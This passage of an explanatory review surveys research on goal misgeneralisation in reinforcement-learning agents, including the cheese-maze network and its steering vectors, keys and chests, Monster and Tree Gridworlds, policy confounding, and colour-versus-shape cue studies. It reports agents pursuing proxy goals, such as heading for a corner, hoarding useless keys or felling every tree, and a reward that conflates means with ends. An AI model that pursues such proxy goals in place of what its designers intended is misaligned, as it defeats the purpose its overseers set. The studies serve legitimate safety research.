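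Langosco and colleagues also trained networks on mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere within a region in the upper right. The corner then predicted the cheese's position only imperfectly, and they were somewhat surprised that agents kept using it as a cue until the region was quite large. One of these networks has since become the main test case for people trying to find a wrong goal inside an agent.

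### A network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose to study the network trained with cheese that was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese was outside the 5×5 region and the agent had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the top-right corner. They call the square where the two routes split the decision square.

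The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In most of the others it went towards the corner, and occasionally it reached neither. "Goes to the cheese" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "goes to the corner", although someone who watched only the failures would choose the second description.

Three distances predicted the choice better than either label: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. A simple statistical model using these distances predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the mouse would get the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

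A single fixed goal might produce the same pattern. A mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner, and preferred earlier rewards to later ones, would also go for the cheese when it was close and skip it when it was far away. But its choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the straight-line distance across a wall that it has to walk around. In Mini and colleagues' data, the straight-line distance from the decision square helps to predict the choice even when the number of steps is held constant, so visual closeness itself seems to draw the mouse towards the cheese. They are confident that the number of steps influences the choice but more cautious about the straight-line distance, so this evidence weakens the single-goal explanation without ruling it out.

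During training, the cheese moved among 25 squares, so this network had to learn to find it within that region, and some of that ability carried over to the rest of the maze. Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue it outside the top right at all. Their finding of several goals thus applies to agents whose cue was slightly unreliable in training. An agent whose cheese never moved may have learned little more than to go to the corner.

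### Finding the cheese inside the network

Each convolutional layer turns its input into a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a grid, called an activation, corresponds roughly to one part of the picture. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations each. Mini and colleagues examined these channels in mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose positive activations moved with the cheese.

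A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting the mouse's moves, so researchers tested for an effect by replacing the activations of these 11 channels with the network's activations from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely, but not exclusively, through the position of the cheese.

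A stricter comparison gave weaker results. Here Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the probabilities of moves over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Other maze chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters only for the tracking channels. However, replacing these channels has a fair-sized effect even when the cheese is in the same place, which suggests that they also carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked the cheese. They add that the same average could come from many trivial changes or from a few at important squares.

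Mini and colleagues raised one of the 32,768 activations in a layer to +5.5, choosing one in channel 55, which tracks cheese. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top right corner. The mouse often ignored the edit when the target was far from that route, much as it ignores real cheese there.

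To compare methods, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to a target square. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all 11 channels. Because these are probabilities per step, the chance of reaching the target is lower for any path longer than one step. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that nobody has found.

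Mini and colleagues could also weaken the mouse's attraction to the cheese or strengthen its attraction to the corner. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in most of the examples they show, it behaved as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the vector did not increase the mouse's attraction to the cheese. They made a top-right vector by comparing two versions of a maze, one of which had a path to the extreme top right. Adding that vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In the example they show, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects. The network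 therefore handles attraction to the cheese at least partly separately from attraction to the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer have a plain meaning, such as "go up" or "go right". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the top right 5×5 region, but they often still point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. Together with the cheese-tracking channels, this suggests that the agent can wrongly head for the corner even when the network represents the cheese's location.

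None of this explains how the network gets from the position of the cheese to a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticizes Mini and colleagues' study, and others like it, for finding what a network represents but not the algorithm it has learned. It then describes how a network plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reads an agent's planned path from its activations using very small statistical models, some with only 160 parameters. Both studies are about planning rather than wrong goals, but their methods could show whether a corner-seeking mouse plans a route to the corner or just follows learned turns.

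Another way to avoid this difficulty is to train a policy that people can read from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, which choose each move through explicit tests on the observation. Its case study is a gridworld in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves during training. A designer can read the tree and check, before the goal is moved, whether any test refers to the goal's position. This check is easy in a small gridworld, but a policy that works from raw pixels would be much harder to write as a readable tree.

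### Direction first, then place, then cheese

The cue an agent follows can also change during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this in an 11×11 room with no inner walls. They put the cheese in the top left corner in some episodes and on a random square in the rest. The mouse could start anywhere and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted so that quicker routes earned more. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate exactly how good each policy was.

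In a typical run with the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes, the mouse went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It took a shortest route to the top left corner, and passed over the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It took a shortest route to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time and gave way to the next fairly suddenly. In the first stage, the mouse followed only a direction, but the walls of the room eventually brought it to the corner, so someone who saw only where it ended up might have thought its goal was to reach a place. In the middle stage, the mouse did respond to the cheese, but only when reaching it required no detour. If training had stopped there, the designers would have had a mouse that was competent at seeking the corner, even though most of its training episodes had put the cheese at random.

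Elliott and colleagues explain the order by a trade-off between performance and simplicity. In their idealised model of learning, the learner favours the policy with the smallest value of nG + λ log n, where n is the number of episodes so far, G is the policy's regret (how much less return it earns than the best policy), and λ measures its complexity. Early on, the learner can favour a simple policy despite its higher regret. It switches to a more complex policy with lower regret once n/log n exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. With made-up differences of 100 in complexity and 0.1 in regret, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes. If the cheese leaves the corner less often, heading for the corner loses less return, so the difference in regret shrinks and the switch comes later. Halving that difference to 0.05 delays the switch to about 19,800 episodes.

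The measured complexity rose as the model predicts. Across 25 trained networks, the average estimate was 28 in the initial stage, 126 in the middle stage and 329 in the last. But Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that how closely ordinary training follows the idealised model is still an open question. The sequence of stages can also vary. When they discounted later rewards less steeply and placed the cheese at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, the mouse went from following a direction to seeking the cheese without passing through the corner stage.

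These networks learned without a critic, using only the returns that the mouse actually earned. A policy can therefore come to favour a direction or a corner even without errors from a critic.

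## Useful objects and the agent's own habits as cues

The corner in the cheese maze predicted reward only because the cheese happened to be there. A key that opens a chest is different, because the agent needs it to earn the reward. Getting the key is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only because it leads to something else. An agent that goes after keys is usually doing the right thing, so it is hard to notice when it has started to treat keys as the goal.

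### Keys with nothing to open

Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's keys-and-chests task by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. The agent walks through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the agent loses the key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

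Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests. The agent can use every key to open a chest, so collecting all five wastes nothing. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the sixth key is useless, and fetching it only delays the reward.

The trained agent still routinely went out of its way to collect every key in the maze, including the useless ones, before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. This second mistake suggests that the agent was responding to how a key looks, regardless of whether the key was useful at that moment.

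The two mistakes reduce the agent's reward by very different amounts. Langosco and colleagues discounted later rewards only slightly, so a detour to a useless key barely reduces the value of the last chest. An agent that chases the keys on display until the episode ends never opens that chest. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this average doesn't show how much each mistake contributed. The two kinds of maze may also have differed in how many chests an agent could open.

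Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike the corner, this proxy matched the true goal only imperfectly even in training, where an agent that collected keys but avoided chests would have received no reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a version of the task to compare training methods.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

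Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Monster Gridworld, a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and can carry up to ten shields. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses one point if one collides with it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and that shield. Each turn, every monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them.

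Shields give no reward themselves, but a shield that absorbs a collision saves a point, as much as an apple is worth, and removes a monster that could have attacked again. A shield can therefore be worth more than an apple while monsters remain, but it is worth nothing once they are all gone. The best policy focuses on shields first and apples later.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. For each length they trained ten networks, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25 steps had little experience of a world without them. When tested, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly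 like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

The designers changed only the episode length in this test. The agent itself created the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters.

Training contained information that could have distinguished the two goals, since the agents earned points for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But it included too few situations in which preferring shields reduced their score. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, though they did not ignore apples altogether. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the experiment shows that it can happen but little about how often it does.

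### Why the earlier step is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are "denser" than the true goal, meaning that agents achieve them more often. Suppose an untrained agent happens to find a key in one of every ten episodes, and goes on to open a chest in one of every ten of those. It then has ten episodes with a key to learn from for every episode with an opened chest.

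A key earns no reward, so the agent would learn little from those extra episodes without the critic. After the agent opens a few chests, the critic can learn that holding a key tends to come before a reward. Its estimate of future reward then rises as soon as the agent picks up a key, and training makes the moves that led to the key more likely, even in an episode that ends before the agent reaches a chest.

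The critic's estimate of this is accurate in the training mazes, where a key predicts reward, but only because there are always chests left to open. The agent gets no practice in checking whether any remain, and a policy that doesn't check gets just as much reward.

This explanation is plausible, though Langosco and colleagues offer it only as one possible reason. It works best for the early stages of training, because a well-trained agent in a maze full of chests opens one with nearly every key, and so picks up keys about as often as it opens chests. The scarcity of keys may matter as much as density. Because chests were plentiful in training, an agent looking for keys would come across enough chests on its way. Finding keys was the difficult part of the task, and a policy focused on it earned nearly all the available reward. The experiment changed the ratio of keys to chests only between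 training and test, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Pursuing a proxy can also help a learner. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward when trained on a proxy reward.

### When a means counts as an end

Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster, a technique called reward shaping. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that even a small reward of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

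They distinguish a state's reward from its value. The reward, r, is what the agent earns in that state. The value, V, measures how much the state improves the agent's prospects, assuming that it acts as well as possible from then on. Holding a key has no reward but a high value. A faulty reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or of zero point,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the designers are paying the agent for value alone.

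Their example is a world with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move on and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 1.12 if M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

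The instrumental goal has a high value because an agent that has reached it has already finished the long wait. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. Suppose the designers' reward function has a β of 0.13. It then gives a reward of 0.87 × (−1) + 0.13 × 16.8, or about 1.31, for each step at the instrumental goal, and about 19.9 at the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal therefore receives more per step than one that keeps moving round the three states, which averages 1.24 because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The agent that maximises the faulty reward will stay at the instrumental goal, where its true reward is −1 per step.

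With these numbers, the best policy for the faulty reward changes at a β of about 0.126. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of about 0.002 is enough to change it. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem shows that, in the three-state world, the degree of conflation can be arbitrarily small as long as it stays above some fixed positive number. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the faulty reward earns an average of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

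This world is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often and can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these features, but they leave a general theorem for later work. They point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

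Human feedback can easily produce this kind of reward function. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed, even if nothing good has happened yet. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, and enough comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which amounts to a β of 1.

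Their theorems are about reward misspecification, while the reward function in Keys and Chests was correct. The theorems would apply to that experiment only if the agent had learned a goal that mixed reward with value, and nobody has shown that it did. Still, the second of the two features helps explain why some of the agent's mistakes were so much worse than others. An agent that tries to collect every key in the maze will eventually finish and can then go to the last chest. But it can't collect the keys on display, so they never run out, and trying to reach them can take up the whole episode, much like staying on the top rung.

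### An agent that fells its own forest

In Monster Gridworld, the agent's success put it in a situation that it had rarely met in training. Shah and colleagues took this further in Tree Gridworld, where the agent never stops learning. The world is a 10×10 grid with ten trees, and the agent earns one point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear at random, but more slowly when fewer are left. If n trees remain, the chance of a new one at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11), with a minimum of one in a million. This gives the following chances:

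| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. An agent that keeps nine trees standing can chop down about 29 every hundred steps indefinitely. An agent that chops down the last tree gets one point and then waits a million steps, on average, for the next tree.

The agent began by moving at random and rarely chopped down a tree, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping when only one to three were left, and it felled every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world that Shah and colleagues ran at once. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered. By the end, it showed almost no preference for trees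 when there were six or fewer, and a strong preference when there were seven or more.

Shah and colleagues measured how strongly the agent sought trees by placing a fixed number of them in the grid and replacing each one as soon as the agent chopped it down. They scored the agent's return on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy that always goes for trees gets 1. They show a single run in detail and report the same pattern for other random seeds.

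This failure came from a feedback loop. Early on, the agent was so poor at chopping that every improvement increased its reward, so its experience fitted both "chop trees sustainably" and "chop trees as fast as possible". As the agent got better at chopping, it created a world with few trees, where the two goals require different behaviour. It had almost no experience of such a world because it had previously lacked the skill to create one.

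With no separate test phase, everything that has happened up to a given step counts as training, and whatever the agent does next counts as the test. Continual learning therefore did not prevent the failure, but it let the agent correct its behaviour afterwards. The recovery also depended on the minimum one-in-a-million chance of a new tree appearing in each world at each step. Even if all 256 worlds were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which gave the agent something to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

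It is debatable whether the agent had the wrong goal or just didn't know that felling the last trees would stop new ones from growing. Shah and colleagues say only that one can view the result as goal misgeneralisation. Their definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended behaviour with a little extra tuning, so the long recovery counts against that reading. But leaving a tree standing takes no special skill, and the recovery may have been slow mainly because there was so little reward to learn from.

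### When a habit replaces a memory

In Tree Gridworld the agent's behaviour changed the world. An agent can also create a misleading cue in a world that stays the same, by always taking the same route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy.

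The effect is demonstrated in a gridworld called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to cross the maze to a green or purple goal at the far end. It gains one point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses one point for reaching the other, and loses a tenth of a point for each step. The agent always sees where it is, but it sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its past observations, so it can remember the signal.

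The agent can forget the signal before it reaches the goal if it gets into the habit of taking an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Suppose each path is as short as any route to its goal, and the two don't overlap. An agent on the upper path must then have seen green, so it can choose the goal by its position. It loses no reward as long as it keeps to these two paths.

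To break the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that has seen green and relies only on its position will then go to the purple goal. Agents trained with PPO did well in the original maze and much worse on the ice, even though the ice only moved them to places they could have reached in the original maze but had stopped going to.

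Suau and colleagues also checked whether the agent had stopped using the signal. They swapped green for purple in its stored observations and measured how much the probabilities of its moves changed at each place in the maze. At the beginning of training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect at the upper right, near the goals, so the agent was remembering the signal and using it there, a rule that would have worked on the ice. By 100,000 steps, the swap had an effect only at the start of the maze, so the agent had lost this rule.

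The formal definition compares an agent that reaches a place by following its own policy with one that is put there. The agent's policy takes it to the green goal only after a green signal, so the reward there is always +1. If somebody put the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. A policy confounds what the agent keeps track of (here, its position) when these two cases lead to different predictions about rewards or about what happens next. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever an agent needs less information on its usual routes than the task requires in general, its policy confounds the information it keeps.

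Agents can fail in the same way without forgetting a signal. In the Diversion task, the agent crosses a grid with seven columns and two rows, and it sees its column and row at every step. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore which row it is in. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row, where it needs that information. PPO agents again did worse in the test once they had settled on a route.

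Whether these are wrong goals depends partly on how the behaviour is described. The agent on the ice walks competently to the purple goal, which fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation. But one could equally say that it is still pursuing the matching goal and has lost track of which one that is. In the cheese maze, the designers put the corner cue into the training levels and fixed how often the cheese was somewhere else. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, the experiences that would expose a reliance on position are common while the agent explores and disappear as its behaviour becomes regular.

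Keeping those experiences in the training data should therefore help, and Suau and colleagues found that it often does. They compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's recent steps, with deep Q-learning (DQN), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from samples of them. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN did well in both versions of all three tasks. With a buffer of 10,000, its performance on the ice declined. A larger buffer delays the loss of old experience but does not prevent it. The agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer would have lost its last exploratory steps by about step 30,000 and the large one by about step 120,000.

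Randomness had a similar effect. DQN could do well on the ice even with the small buffer if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. PPO kept its performance on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its own. The same treatment worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor before going to a door at the other end. Random steps rarely take the agent all the way to the door without the key, so its position remains a good guide to whether it has the key.

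Suau and colleagues built these three small worlds to show the effect and make no claim about how common it is in realistic settings. They do cite related findings from larger environments, such as Song and colleagues' 2020 result that video game agents may choose their moves by the game's timer or by background clouds, which move in step with the progress of an agent that always plays the same way.

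### How the advantage function counters a habit

Suau (2025) showed in *Breaking Habits* that PPO's advantage function should help against such habits. The advantage is an action's expected return, called its Q-value, minus the expected return from the present state under the current policy, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. Programmers usually subtract this average to make learning less noisy.

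Suau explains the other benefit with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent gets one point for opening the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points per step. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door. In the test, it starts at location 6 without the key. An agent that relies only on its location will try the door immediately, when it should get the key first.

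The following table gives Suau's figures for moving right, towards the door, from location 6. They are for an agent that ignores the key and so averages over all visits to that location, whether or not it has the key. The rows differ in how likely the policy is to choose the best action.

| Probability of best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Q-value with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
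|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from Q-values gets a push of 1 towards moving right every time it does so with the key, no matter how many times it has done so before. When it mistakenly moves right without the key, the Q-value is 0, so it gets no push in either direction. Over many visits, the agent can learn to move right at location 6 whether or not it has the key.

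With the advantage function, the push for the usual case shrinks as that case becomes routine, from 0.305 to 0.006. The push against the rare mistake grows from 0.695 to 0.994. Suau proves that this always happens. The advantage equals

(1 − p) × (Q − Q̄)

where p is the share of visits that consist of this exact state and action, among all the visits that the agent treats as alike, and Q̄ is the average Q-value of the others. In the first row of the table, the agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of its visits to location 6. The others have an average Q-value of 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523, or 0.305. The more common a case is, the closer 1 − p comes to 0.

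With unlimited samples, learning from Q-values and learning from advantages would give the same average update. The choice between them matters because training uses small batches, which may contain only the common case. In these experiments, PPO learned from batches of 32 steps, and an agent with the policy in the bottom row lacks the key on only about one in a thousand visits to location 6.

On Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, with ten random seeds each, PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those that learned from Q-values did well only in training. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

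This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, in which PPO failed although it normally uses the advantage function. Suau suggests that the cause is normalisation. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains only small advantages from routine moves, this makes them large again and undoes the effect in the table. PPO did badly in the Key2Door test with normalisation and well without it, which supports this explanation. But the two studies also differed in the penalty for each step and in whether the agent could see that it had the key, so comparing them directly does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

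It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reweighting itself. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents that learned from advantages kept using different shortest paths, while those that learned from Q-values settled on one path for each signal. An agent that varies its path can't reliably infer the signal from its position, so it benefits from remembering the signal regardless of the size of each update. Suau does not claim that the advantage function guarantees a sound policy, or that the result carries over to more complex worlds.

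The advantage function can only give more weight to experiences that the agent has. In Key2Door, an agent in training sometimes reaches the door without the key, and the advantage function gives that mistake a lot of weight. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner never makes a comparable mistake during training.

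## Which of several cues the agent learns

A mouse that always finds its cheese in the same corner can learn to go to the corner or to the cheese. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it at a random spot in each maze, so the agent had to find it by sight. In the test mazes, they replaced the yellow line with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour.

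The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted it to pursue lines, but not if they wanted it to pursue yellow objects. Training didn't distinguish between these goals, because the only object in it was a yellow line.

Since shape and colour predicted the reward equally well, the learner's inductive bias must explain which one the agent followed. A feature is salient if this bias makes it influence what the learner pursues more strongly than other features that predict reward equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simple features or features that the network's biases favour. This is hard to use for prediction, because researchers usually find out which features a network favours by training it and watching what it does. Two later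 studies did this on a large scale.

### How the network receives colour

One could conclude from the yellow gem result that these networks prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) mention an argument for this: colour is directly present in the input, while a network has to learn to recognise a shape. They trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task, tested them in over 10 million episodes, and attribute the preference to the way computers encode colour.

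They also found a weakness in the original experiment. The game shrinks its picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. When the agent can see the gem but not the line, choosing the gem is little evidence that it prefers yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore used small 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and new objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and its training levels. They tested each agent in 1,000 mazes. An agent that heads for one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of mazes, so they treated reaching one object in 80% of mazes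 as a full preference.

Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. (These colour channels are part of the input, unlike the cheese-tracking channels inside the maze network described earlier.) Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a network can detect a yellow line in either of two channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

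| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that has learned to look for its goal in the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to a yellow gem instead. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, and it goes to the line because the line looks exactly like its training goal in that channel. An agent that relies on the red channel would make the opposite choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this reliance on one channel is the main cause of the apparent preference for colour, and they consider the choice of channel arbitrary.

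Several results support Ramanauskas and Şimşek. When they removed the game's textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. Agents that had to choose between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some use both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents, less than they expected.

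Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so every agent should have been able to recognise it, yet about half pursued the red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this, so the choice of channel probably only partly explains which cue the agents pursue.

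### Different agents from the same training

An agent's preference among cues can vary with the random seed, even when the network and the algorithm stay the same. Langosco and colleagues saw the preference for the gem with several random seeds, but with 100 seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some agents that navigated just as well and had no preference. With the green line, they found agents with opposite preferences.

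Some outcomes were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated very well. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

An inductive bias therefore makes some solutions more common than others, but which one a particular agent learns can depend on the random seed. A designer who has tested one agent can't assume that a second agent, trained the same way but with a different seed, will pursue the same thing in unfamiliar levels.

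### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young varied the objects instead of the seed in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their 8×8 mazes contains a goal object in one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, ring or diamond). They trained one agent with PPO on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in this second stage because it occupies a single colour channel, as red does, and they expected similar results.

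This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the predictive model described below, they added agents whose training mazes sometimes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. This brought the total to 298 agents.

Each test maze contained two objects. The 24 possible objects, which made 276 pairs, included green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, none of which had been a goal in training. Every agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and the result of an episode was the object the agent reached first, or neither if 200 steps passed.

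Agents trained without distractors had never encountered two objects at once, so training did not reward consistent choices between objects. To test whether their choices were consistent anyway, Brown and Young scored each object using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores determines the odds that an agent chooses one over the other. If an agent chooses A three times as often as B, and B twice as often as C, it should choose A six times as often as C, or 86% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

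Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore behaved consistently enough in unfamiliar mazes that it makes sense to ask which features they preferred.

### Shape against colour

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. In agents trained on one goal, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black was the least. The maze walls are also black, which may be why agents trained on black objects learned to rely on shape.

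But the pattern had exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Estimates from Brown and Young's predictive model, fitted to all 298 agents, show the same thing:

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
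| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Red and blue are both stronger cues than the diamond. Salience here depends on the specific feature and on how the specific network receives it, so "shape beats colour" holds only on average across the shapes and colours that Brown and Young chose.

This partly reconciles their results with those of the yellow gem experiment. That experiment compared one shape with one colour, and the shape was hard to see. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, each square shrank to two or three pixels across, so a visible line or gem was at most four coloured pixels. Brown and Young drew each square at 16×16 pixels, enough detail to tell a cross from a ring.

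Visibility can't account for all of the difference, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line in mazes with much larger squares. Shape could still matter under their explanation, however. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both a green line and a yellow gem, so its preference for the line suggests that it also responds to shape. The agent would then detect objects by their colour and choose among them partly by their shape.

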